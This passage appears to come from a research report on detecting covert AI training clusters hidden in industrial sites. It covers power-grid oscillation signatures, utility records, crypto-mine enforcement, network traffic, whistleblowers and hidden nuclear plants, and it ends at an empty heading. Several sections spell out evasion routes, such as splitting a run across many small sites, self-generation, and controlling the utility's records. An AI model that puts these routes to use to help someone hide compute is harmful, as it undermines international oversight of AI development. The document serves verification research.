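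Chips run near maximum power while they calculate and near idle power while they wait for the exchange. Because they all wait at the same time, their drops in power add up instead of canceling out. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by 80 percent almost instantly. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one swing every five seconds and three every second. Chips also pause, less often, when the system saves a copy of the model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that a faster ripple of 5 to 30 hertz can occur on top of the slower cycle.

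The swing at the site's grid connection is smaller than 80 percent, because the other equipment doesn't all pause. If the AI chips take 41 of every 100 watts, as Epoch AI estimates, a site that draws 10 MW would drop by about

10 MW × 0.41 × 0.8 ≈ 3.3 MW.

Mughees and colleagues give a much larger fall for a whole facility, from near full use to 20 or 25 percent. Estimates of the fall at a 10 MW site therefore range from roughly 3 to 8 MW.

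Arc furnaces have made lights flicker for decades, so *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) overstates the case when it calls this behavior unlike that of any earlier industrial facility. But a training job's power swings are regular, while an arc furnace's are random. A swing that repeats every 2.5 seconds occurs 1,440 times an hour. If an analyst lines up those cycles and averages them, random variation largely cancels and the regular swing remains. This could reveal a small cluster beneath a larger, irregular load, as long as the cluster's rhythm held steady for long enough. Compressors and presses also work in cycles, so a regular swing at a factory doesn't prove that a cluster is there.

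The best field evidence comes from Dominion, the utility that serves the data centers of Northern Virginia. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that reviews 160 documents, reports that about a year of high-speed readings there showed a cycle of 0.40 hertz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for grid instability. In another case, they noticed an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz, which investigators traced to a single campus, according to Mughees and colleagues. The owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that bridge short interruptions.

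Both cases show that a utility can detect an unexpected oscillation and find its cause. But the engineers knew the area was full of data centers, and the second oscillation came from power equipment that a chip fab might also own. Most research on the subject uses simulated load profiles, and according to one study Cheerla cites, nobody can confirm real signatures without the facilities' own data.

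Smoothing installed for the grid's sake, with batteries or with settings on the chips, also weakens this signature.

Utilities have little reason to investigate small swings in power demand. Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a customer's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. The 10 MW site above would stay below that limit even at the top of its range.

A fault on the grid could also expose a cluster. When the voltage dips, data centers often switch to batteries and then to generators, and their demand disappears from the grid. In July 2026, a fault in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 3,800 MW. Cheerla notes that a site running on backup generators usually can't return to the grid for 20 to 30 minutes, so a utility might see part of a factory's load vanish and come back half an hour later. But factories also have equipment that is sensitive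 to voltage dips. In Texas, a fault made other customers drop 818 MW, mostly from motor drives.

### Who holds the readings

Utilities keep several kinds of records on large customers, but only some are detailed enough to show a training job. The table uses Dominion's 2.5-second cycle as the example. The sampling rate for grid sensors comes from Cheerla, and the other rates are typical values.

| Record | Usual holder | How often it samples | What a 2.5-second swing would look like |
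|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | local utility | every 15 minutes to once a month | invisible |
| Substation telemetry | utility or grid operator | every few seconds | distorted |
| Grid sensor (phasor measurement unit) | transmission company | 30 or 60 times a second | clear |
| Fault recorder | transmission company or customer | up to thousands of times a second, often only during a fault | clear, if the device is recording |
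| Interconnection request | utility, sometimes a regulator | once, with updates | absent, though the file may state what the site is for |

If power use swings every 2.5 seconds, a 15-minute reading averages 360 swings into one number. In data from a substation that reports every four seconds, the same swings appear to be ten seconds apart. Grid sensors avoid this problem, but transmission companies place them to monitor the grid, and one sensor may cover many customers.

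Concern about blackouts is now producing better records of large computing sites. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC tells utilities to ask large computing customers what their sites are for, such as training AI, serving it to users or mining cryptocurrency. Utilities should also ask how fast the load can change, what share goes to computing equipment and whether the site can generate its own power. NERC also calls for fault recorders and for a new study when an owner converts a site to a very different use, such as from crypto mining to AI training. In Missouri, the utility Evergy already requires high-speed monitors at its large customers' sites, according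 to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.* (2025).

NERC can't penalize a utility for ignoring the alert. In late October, its board adopted its first binding standards for computing loads, but these still have to go to the federal regulator and nobody can enforce them yet. NERC was also planning to register computing sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and contain over 1 MW of computing equipment. A stand-alone cluster of 10,000 H100s would fall just short, at 17 to 19 MW. On a plain reading, the same cluster inside a 100 MW factory would count, because the factory exceeds 20 MW and the cluster exceeds 1 MW, but the owner would still have to disclose the computers.

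### What another state could see

Foreign governments have no right to any of these records. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. With a good estimate of the energy reaching a data center, an analyst could calculate roughly how many operations it performed. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. At a factory, the analyst would first have to separate the energy used by the cluster from the energy used by the production lines.

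National statistics allow a cruder check. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. This method might reveal a discrepancy in a whole economy, but it would not identify a particular factory.

An embassy could also measure the grid from an ordinary wall outlet. The frequency of the alternating current is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it rises when demand suddenly falls. The loss of 3,800 MW in July 2026 sent it from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. In proportion, switching off a 10 MW cluster would raise it by

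0.092 Hz × 10 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 0.00024 Hz.

Grid frequency commonly varies by about 0.02 hertz, roughly eighty times as much. Rapid swings would be even fainter, because the heavy rotors of power-station turbines resist quick changes in speed.

Power swings can travel a long way through a grid under the right conditions. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida produced swings of about 200 MW, and according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), they were still 50 MW when they reached New England. If a quarter of a 10 MW cluster's swing traveled as far, at most 2 MW would arrive, on lines that carry hundreds of megawatts. A gigawatt site, swinging by at least 300 MW, could plausibly be noticed abroad if its swings came close to one of the grid's natural frequencies. Even then, a single sensor could detect the oscillation but not locate its source.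 That would take many sensors close to the source, which in practice means the suspect state's own.

### The search for illegal crypto mines

The search for illegal crypto mines is the closest thing to a real test of whether electricity data can reveal a hidden AI data center. Many of the mines were in factories or warehouses, and utilities and police have searched for them for years with full access to the meters.

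Iran's subsidized electricity made it attractive to miners. In June 2019, after an unusual jump in electricity use, the authorities seized about 1,000 machines from two abandoned factories that together drew 1 MW. By January 2021, the state power company reported 45,000 confiscated machines with a combined draw of 95 MW. That June, Tehran's police chief announced the largest haul up to then, 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory in the west of the city. At the same 2.1 kilowatts per machine, the factory would have used

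7,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 15 MW,

nearly as much as 10,000 H100s. An industrial building in a capital city had therefore held a load of about the size that matters here, and the authorities did eventually find it. Announcements of this kind usually give the number of machines and seldom say how long the site had been running. For an AI agreement that would be the more important figure, because a training run may need only ninety days.

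Malaysia has found far more sites, but most were probably small. In November 2025, the energy ministry said that illegal miners at 13,827 premises had cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average loss of about 330,000 ringgit per site would cover an 84-kilowatt load for a year, which is not enough to run 100 H100s. The utility looked for tampered meters and kept a database of the owners and tenants of suspect buildings. Search teams also flew drones to look for unexpected heat.

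In the Chinese city of Tianjin, police seized 600 machines in 2018 after the grid company noticed that 28 percent of the electricity on one line was going missing. The miners had bypassed their meter. Utilities can detect this by comparing two readings:

missing energy = energy sent down the line − total of the customers' meters.

Power lines always lose a few percent of their electricity as heat. If the gap between the electricity supplied to a line and the amount its customers' meters record is much larger than that, somebody is probably stealing power, and the utility can then check those customers one by one.

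China banned all crypto mining in 2021, which turned the search for illegal mines into a national campaign. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so neither number is exact. Local officials may also have tolerated some mines. Still, much of the industry seems to have survived the ban, even though the government could demand any utility's records.

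Miners have an advantage over AI developers in staying hidden, because mining machines work independently and an owner can spread them over dozens of buildings. The chips in an AI cluster have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier in one place. The survival of thousands of small Malaysian sites is therefore weak evidence that a 10 MW AI cluster would survive too, and the Tehran factory is a better comparison.

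In other respects, a state would have a much easier time than the miners. Many of them were caught because they stole electricity, and a state has no need to steal from a utility it controls. It could supply the cluster through the factory's own meter and pay the bill, so the utility's staff would have no missing energy to find or report. Foreigners could see the utility's records only if an agreement gave them access, and even then the state might hand over false ones. The detection record of these campaigns therefore mainly shows how well searches work when the utility helps the searchers.

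A company hiding a cluster from its own government would fall between the two. It would probably pay its bills, avoiding the miners' most common mistake, but it could not alter the utility's data. If the government suspected the company, it could have a high-speed monitor installed and wait for a training job to start.

### Lawful sites with a flat load

Even with good records, searchers would have to rule out the innocent sites that match what they are looking for. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 crypto-mining sites in the United States, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The average is at least 75 MW per site, and the largest sites reach 500 MW. The EIA tried to survey miners in early 2024 but dropped the survey after the industry sued. The US government did not have a complete list even of the lawful sites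 on its own territory.

Data centers add many more sites to the list of suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese and privately used sites. Factories with steady loads and some hospital and university campuses add still more. Investigators can easily cross off known mines and data centers, but this assumes that each site is used as its owner claims. A crypto mine could itself hide an AI data center, since it already has a power supply and cooling plant.

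The number of sites with a similar load rises quickly as clusters get smaller. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, which is the load of 100 H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded figures. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration also run around the clock at that level, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of such mid-size businesses in the millions in the United States alone.

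High-speed readings could rule out many of these innocent explanations. Mining machines run independently, so a mine's total load shouldn't rise and fall regularly every few seconds, and neither should a smelter's. If a load that looks flat in hourly data turned out to have a strong, regular swing like this, few of the explanations would be left. Finding no such swing would be much less useful, because an AI cluster might be serving users that week, or its power might be smooth for one of the reasons already given. Installing a sensor at every large customer would be a big project, so utilities would more likely start with sites that looked suspicious for some other reason.

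### When the site makes its own power

NERC's questions about on-site generation would not reach a site without a grid connection, since utilities put them only to customers that connect to the grid. With no utility record to consult, searchers would need others, beginning with fuel. Suppose that gas generators supply 10 MW and turn a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. They then need 30 MW of gas, or

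30 MW × 24 hours = 720 MWh a day.

This is about 72,000 cubic meters of gas a day. If the gas comes by pipeline, the gas company meters it, so the evidence is in its records instead of the electricity company's. The same energy in diesel would fill two or three road tankers a day, which people could count at the gate or in satellite images.

| Trace of a 10 MW gas-fired supply | Approximate size | Who could see it |
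|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 72,000 m³ of gas a day | gas supplier |
| Carbon dioxide | 145 tonnes a day | an emissions regulator, if the owner reports it |
| Waste heat from the generators | 20 MW, mostly in hot exhaust | a thermal camera nearby |
| Permit | depends on local law | regulator, and often the public |

The European Union's emissions trading system, for example, covers plants that can burn more than 20 MW of fuel, so this one would need a permit and would have to report its emissions every year. If the state itself wanted to hide the cluster, permits would be no more trustworthy than meter readings. Physical evidence, such as the thermal images of the Memphis turbines, doesn't depend on honest paperwork. Pollution satellites would help less. The European instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide, a gas in turbine exhaust, has pixels several kilometers wide, so it is better suited to large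 power stations than to a 10 MW generator.

Adding generators to a factory would therefore replace one record with several new traces. A factory that has run its own power plant for years is harder to check, because it may never have had a detailed utility record and its exhaust and fuel deliveries are already routine. At the Alba smelter, a 10 MW cluster would raise fuel use at one of the power plants by about 0.6 percent, and ordinary changes in the weather or the turbines' condition could easily account for that. Wasil and colleagues mention hiding a data center inside a power plant. The power would then never pass through a customer's meter, so an inspector would need the plant's own records of fuel burned and electricity sent out.

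## Fibre, network traffic and human sources

A hidden cluster needs a data connection and staff as well as electricity. The connection is a weaker signature than the power supply, because most of a training cluster's traffic never leaves the building. The staff may be a greater risk to secrecy, but there is little evidence on how often people in their position come forward.

### Traffic inside and outside the fence

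The cables between the chips are short. Teague and colleagues write that copper cables between racks work up to about 3 meters, and that the optical cables to the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 meters. If each of 10,000 H100s has its own 400 Gbit/s connection, as in Nvidia's standard servers, the chips can together send

10,000 × 400 Gbit/s = 4 million Gbit/s.

Very little of this has to cross the fence. A language model reads text as tokens, which are word fragments of about four bytes each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. With 405 billion parameters, as many as the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the earlier example run of 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations would read

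3.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 × 10⁹) ≈ 14 trillion tokens,

or about 56 terabytes of text. Over 100 days, that averages 52 Mbit/s, which a home broadband connection can carry. Three large hard drives could hold all of it, and the finished model would take up less than one terabyte.

The table compares this with other uses of the same chips. It assumes that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when serving users and that a round of training takes ten seconds. In the last row, the sites compress their updates 150-fold and exchange them only every 19 rounds, in line with Rahman's simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

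| Use of the outside connection | What crosses the fence | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training at one site | 56 TB of text over 100 days | 0.05 Gbit/s |
| Serving text to users | 10 million tokens a second | 0.3 Gbit/s |
| Training across two sites, exchanging full updates every round | 810 GB every 10 seconds | 650 Gbit/s |
| Training across two sites, with fewer and smaller updates | 5.4 GB every 190 seconds | 0.2 Gbit/s |

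Only conventional training across sites needs an exceptional network connection. Serving images or video would take far more bandwidth than serving text. A cluster that serves text would stand out more for the number of users it communicates with than for its traffic volume.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a bandwidth limit for declared sites that would let text through but block training across sites, and gives the example of a group of 128 chips. At the rates assumed here, that group would send only 4 Mbit/s of text, while a cross-site training run would still need about 200 Mbit/s, so the limit could work. It would work much less well on a connection shared by thousands of chips, because serving text and the newer kind of cross-site training would then need similar rates.

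### What an outsider could see of the fibre

| Trace | What it could reveal | What an electronics campus would have anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Trenches and new ducts | a new route into the site, until workers restore the surface | existing ducts, which may have room for more cable |
| Permits to dig up roads | the route and the applicant | permits for earlier connections and repairs |
| Orders to a telecom carrier | the two ends of the line and its capacity | orders for fast lines, often by two separate routes |
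| Traffic volume | the amount and timing of data, even if the owner encrypts it | backups, design files and camera footage that can easily exceed 52 Mbit/s |

This comparison is based on ordinary telecom practice, not on tests at real factories. It suggests that a training run at a single site would not make an electronics campus's network use look unusual. An order for several hundred gigabits a second of network capacity would be harder to explain, especially at a smelter. If the owner leases unused fibre and connects its own equipment, though, the carrier knows the route but not the volume of traffic.

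### Dividing the cluster

Newer training methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their changes, instead of exchanging updates after every round. Rahman simulated a developer who uses these methods to keep every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The sites have only 100 Mbit/s connections, and the developer has up to two years.

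| Operations, after losses from dividing the run | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 10²⁵ operations, dividing the run costs about three times as much as training in one place. The last column matters more for larger runs, because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model and the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. A run across 101 sites would use as many operations as GPT-4's training, but the model would only be as good as one trained at a single site with less than 40 percent of those operations. Going from 34 to 4,706 sites raises the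 cost more than 120-fold, while the equivalent single-site run grows little more than threefold. A developer could therefore break a strict treaty cheaply by dividing training among very many sites, but competing with the leading developers this way would be very expensive.

A site with 16 H100s draws about 30 kilowatts, far too little for satellites or a utility to pick out. Rahman concludes that enforcement against such sites would have to rely on network monitoring and on people at the scene. A regulator who found one site might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

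Dividing the computing among fewer, larger sites is probably the greater concern for industrial sites. If ten sites held 1,000 H100s each, each would draw under 2 MW, below the size at which cooling towers become common. In the simulation, splitting the work between two small sites loses 20 percent of their computing, and splitting it among seven loses 40 percent. Losses for ten larger sites could be roughly similar, or lower if they trained a larger model.

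These results are extrapolated from smaller experiments. The simulation was most recently checked against Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet. Its participants spent 94.5 percent of the time computing rather than waiting for data, and they compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. This supports the bandwidth estimates but is little evidence of how thousands of sites would perform.

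Regulators could also set the limit by memory. The cheapest way to match Llama 3.1 in the simulation uses 50 of Nvidia's older A100s per site. These 50 chips count as only 16 H100-equivalents but have about three times as much memory as 16 H100s. Rahman therefore recommends that owners also register clusters above a memory threshold.

### China's test network

In late 2025, Gizmodo (2025) described China's Future Network Test Facility as a giant pool of AI computing across 40 cities, with 55,000 km of optical fibre. It attributed the news to the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. Tom's Hardware calls what is probably the same facility the China Environment for Network Innovation, and describes it as an experimental research network whose early demonstrations focused on moving data.

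The nearest thing to an official account is China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), which the Chinese Academy of Engineering republished. It reports that data that would have taken 699 days to send over the traditional internet arrived in 1.6 hours. China Daily gives the amount as 72 terabytes, sent from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei. The rate was therefore

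72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 Gbit/s.

That is fast, but the comparison with 699 days assumes an ordinary connection of under 10 Mbit/s. The test also transferred a file rather than training a model, so it does not measure how efficiently distant data centers could work together on one training run.

A more relevant example is a field trial by China Telecom. According to Developing Telecoms, the company used data centers in different regions for AI training, with software that locates faults within seconds and recovers within minutes. This is the company's account of its own system, and it concerns openly operated data centers with a carrier's full cooperation.

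### Sound, vibration and magnetic fields

Microphones, like seismic sensors, would have to be very close to a site to pick up its machinery. If a 10 MW cluster has six air-cooled chillers, each with a typical sound power of 100 decibels, together they would produce about 100 decibels at one meter. The level falls by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so the noise would fade into an industrial area's background of about 50 decibels after roughly 300 meters. At that range, checking one factory would take a handful of microphones, but covering an area the size of South Korea would take more than 350,000.

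Sound travels farther in water than in air. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor could detect the transformers of a very large underwater cluster from 5 to 20 km away. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply, but so does the electrical equipment of ships, wind farms and pumping stations. The hum would be even less informative at a factory, which has its own transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten list geophysical sensing and signals intelligence among the ways to find hidden sites, but they do not estimate the smallest cluster that either could detect. They note that concealment can suppress the signals.

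A magnetic sensor might give a more specific result. The magnetic field around a site's supply cable rises and falls with the load, so it would show the regular swings in power demand from a training job. Ten meters from a buried 22-kilovolt cable carrying 10 MW, the field would be very roughly 60 nanotesla, about a thousandth of the Earth's. At 100 meters, it would be a hundred times weaker and probably lost among the fields of other equipment. Inspectors could use such a sensor to check a utility's records independently, but they would need to get close to the cable.

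### Builders, technicians and researchers

Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible sources. Electricians and cooling engineers would know how much equipment went into the building, technicians would know that it was full of AI chips, and researchers would know what they were training but perhaps not where the chips were. Suppliers of specialized parts would know what they had delivered. At an electronics campus, many of these people could believe the work was lawful.

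Baker and colleagues think that disguising a data center as another kind of facility would probably require more accomplices than building it openly. Teague and colleagues think that staff at an industrial site attract little attention. Both views can be right, since a disguise could mean that more people know the secret but fewer outsiders notice the staff.

Published headcounts are for AI developers, not hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, and many of the people listed would never need to visit a data center.

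Running the site itself would take a rough minimum of 15 people, not counting the builders. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, and the site would need one post each for servers, for power and cooling, and for security. The next table shows the chance that at least one person reports the site, if everyone who knows about it acts independently.

| People who know | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance of reporting |
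|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

The probabilities per person are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A state would also choose its staff for loyalty and watch them. Dividing the cluster would make a leak more likely, because every extra site brings in more people. AI could make a leak less likely if it replaced researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Somebody would still have to replace faulty parts.

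### What might make people report

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, while another verification study, by Baker and colleagues, calls their effectiveness unclear. Neither judgment is based on a trial with AI workers.

The closest evidence on whistleblowers comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases. At least 90 percent worked for the organization they reported, and at least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Because the sample contains only successful and well-known cases, it can't show how many people knew of wrongdoing and stayed silent.

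Several findings are discouraging for a search for hidden data centers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their own organization, which in a state's secret project would mean telling the violator. At least 90 percent understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, whereas a technician in a disguised data center might not know that it was undeclared. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but a training run might be over in ninety days.

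Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects and suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. Scher models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. If the violator were a state, there might be no penalty to share, so the reward would need another source of funding.

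Inspectors could interview people who would not come forward themselves. Scher estimates that researchers able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to keep track of. A list of those researchers would not include technicians at a hidden site, and inspectors might have no reason to interview the technicians until they already suspected the site. Inspectors also could not count on detecting lies, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. States could also recruit informants or intercept communications without the other side's consent, as they have done in searches for secret nuclear programs.

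Acting on a report can expose the person who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that an organization may never see the report but does see the resulting inspection. If only 15 people knew about the cluster, the owner would have few suspects. The paper proposes that inspectors choose some of their targets at random, so that a visit does not prove that anyone talked. If nine out of ten visits were random, the owner would have much less reason to suspect an informant, but inspectors would also visit many more factories that had no hidden cluster.

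## Intelligence cases: nuclear plants hidden in industrial settings

Governments have hidden nuclear plants behind ordinary-looking buildings for decades, and outsiders have exposed several of them. These cases offer some evidence of how an industrial cover fails. Most of the plants enriched uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in the natural metal to about 90 percent for a bomb. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas in fast rotors, use little electricity. Two other methods use far more: electromagnetic separators bend beams of charged uranium with huge magnets, and gaseous diffusion plants pump the gas through fine membranes thousands of times.

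| Site | Cover | Scale | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | watch factory | up to 19 centrifuges tested with uranium | about 8 years | published reports, then uranium particles |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | transformer factory | 8 large separators running, 70 planned in the main building | about 17 months after installation began | wartime bombing, a defector and inspections |
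| Kangson, North Korea (disputed) | anonymous building in a steel town | one large hall | about 15 years from the public, much less from US intelligence | a defector |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, Soviet Union | closed city left off maps | about 900 MW | power use unknown to the CIA until 1959 | a censored magazine photograph |

### A watch factory in Tehran

The Kalaye Electric Company belonged to Iran's atomic energy organization. It was reportedly registered as a watchmaker, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed the work there in a series of reports to its board. One of them, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), dates the start of centrifuge research at the company's workshop to 1995. Iran assembled and tested centrifuges there from 1997 to 2002 and fed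 uranium gas into at most 19 of them. So few machines would have added little to the street's electricity use.

The agency's first lead came from published reports. It asked Iran about them in February 2003, according to the IAEA's June 2003 report. Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that anyone had used uranium there. Iran had no duty to declare a parts workshop and argued that it did not have to admit inspectors or let them take samples. In March, officials kept inspectors out of one building, saying that it was a storeroom and that they had no keys.

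Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May but could not take samples until August. By then, Iran had considerably modified the rooms, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

Inspectors had also found 1.9 kg of imported uranium gas missing from two cylinders, which Iran blamed on leaking valves and summer heat. The IAEA's experts doubted that Iran could have developed the centrifuges at its new plant in Natanz without testing them with the gas. Iran eventually admitted that the missing gas had gone to Kalaye, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. Rebuilding the rooms could not account for the missing uranium. Even so, eight months passed between the agency's first question and the admission,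 long enough for two ninety-day AI training runs.

### A buried power line at Tarmiya

Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, was far larger. Davis and Kay, who had both served on the inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, put the cost of the complex at $2 to $3 billion in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. They describe a main building of about 80 by 120 meters with room for 70 separators. Two side buildings held 132 one-megawatt transformers, which drew on an on-site substation of 175 MW, enough to power about 100,000 H100s.

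Iraq hid Tarmiya's power supply by running a 30-kilovolt underground line to the site from a major substation several kilometers away. The site also lacked the air defenses and rows of fences that usually surround a sensitive plant, because the entire area was a military exclusion zone and it did not need them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that the chemical plant had triple filters to keep telltale traces out of the air. The FAS account of the power supply differs somewhat, giving the distant substation a capacity of 150 MW and not mentioning the substation at the site.

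Iraq told the first inspectors that the site was a transformer factory. FAS calls this claim implausible, but it accounted for some of the most conspicuous equipment.

Most of the supply was not yet in use. Only eight separators were running when the war began in January 1991. If the load rose in step with the number of separators, these eight needed

132 to 175 MW × 8 ÷ 70 ≈ 15 to 20 MW,

about as much as 10,000 H100s. Western intelligence had not worked out what the plant was for, though the plant had been running for only a few months.

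Tarmiya's cover failed in stages. During the war, analysts listed the site as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. An American plane that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the building was important, and they bombed it heavily, along with a complex at Ash Sharqat that was identical to Tarmiya. In May 1991, the first inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles but were still unsure what the main building had contained. During their visit, a defector who claimed to be an electrical engineer left Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic project.

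Observers also noticed that the Iraqis kept burying, digging up and moving large iron discs. Inspectors tried to examine the equipment, but they gave at least six hours' notice each time, and Iraq frustrated every attempt. On 28 June they arrived at a military compound unannounced. Guards kept them out, but from a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leave through the back. Some of the inspectors chased the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq's attempts to rescue the equipment had revealed more than the buildings had, and it declared its enrichment program soon afterwards.

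Davis and Kay describe the failure to consider electromagnetic separation as a major intelligence error. The United States had used the method in the Manhattan Project, but experts thought it too unpromising for anyone to choose again. The parts drew no attention either, because export controls did not cover them. Iraq ordered the iron magnet cores in rough form from a European foundry and machined them at home. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *EMIS Procurement*, buying parts without revealing their purpose was critical to the program's secrecy. A search for hidden data centers could fail in a similar way if it covered only the equipment found in known data centers.

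Inspectors may have noticed the plant's power supply sooner than FAS suggests. In a transcript from the American laboratory PNNL, an inspector describes Tarmiya, one of the first two sites the team chose to visit, as having "lots of electrical power". However, this is a later recollection, and the bombing had already drawn attention to the site.

Iraq's nuclear program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, but the plant was not exposed before the war. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the program, about 27 would have done so. Davis and Kay mention one defector, who came forward after the war. Intelligence services may have had other informants they never revealed, and many of the workers probably did not know what they were building.

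### The disputed building at Kangson

The suspected North Korean enrichment plant at Kangson stands at the edge of Chollima, a town near Pyongyang known for its steelworks. Satellite images in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) show that the main building's roof was complete by January 2003, 15 years before the public heard about the site.

The original information about the Kangson site came from a defector, according to *On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* (Albright, 2018). Albright also had descriptions of the building from government sources but could not find it. Gudbergsdottir, writing for the Middlebury Institute in California, reports that researchers there began searching after learning the site's supposed name. They identified a building, and *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*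 announced the find in The Diplomat in July 2018.

Other specialists disagreed about what the building was for. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) noted that intelligence agencies had watched it for more than a decade without settling the question, and argued that the location suggested some other use. In 2020, Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, concluded that the building was better suited to making centrifuge parts. He thought it lacked the infrastructure for enrichment, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*. His evidence included a picture of melted snow on the roof in December 2013. The melted snow shows that the building was heated, but a parts factory would probably be heated too.

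The evidence has since shifted toward enrichment. In September 2024, North Korean media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. NK News' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* reported an analysis that placed him at Kangson, but the analysis came from the research center that had identified the site in 2018. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* found experts divided between Kangson, the known nuclear complex at Yongbyon and a third location. Lewis and Lair's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* notes that the head of the IAEA referred to "the Kangson enrichment plant" in June 2025. IAEA inspectors have not worked in North Korea since 2009, so this judgment too relies on evidence gathered from a distance.

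Estimates of the plant's capacity also varied. The Diplomat calculated from the floor area that Kangson could produce 20 percent more enriched uranium than Yongbyon. An American intelligence source told the magazine that Kangson produced twice as much, while Jeffrey Lewis, who led the Middlebury team, thought the size of the hall did not imply a significantly larger capacity. Analysts would face a similar problem estimating a hidden cluster's computing power from the size of its building.

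Analysts now use Kangson as a template for identifying other sites. The IAEA drew attention to a new building at Yongbyon partly because its dimensions resembled Kangson's, and Lewis and Lair matched the IAEA's description to a building with a central hall of about 95 by 24 meters. Epoch AI used a known Amazon data center in the same way. But if analysts are wrong about the first building, they may repeat the mistake with the second.

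### Reading the Urals power grid

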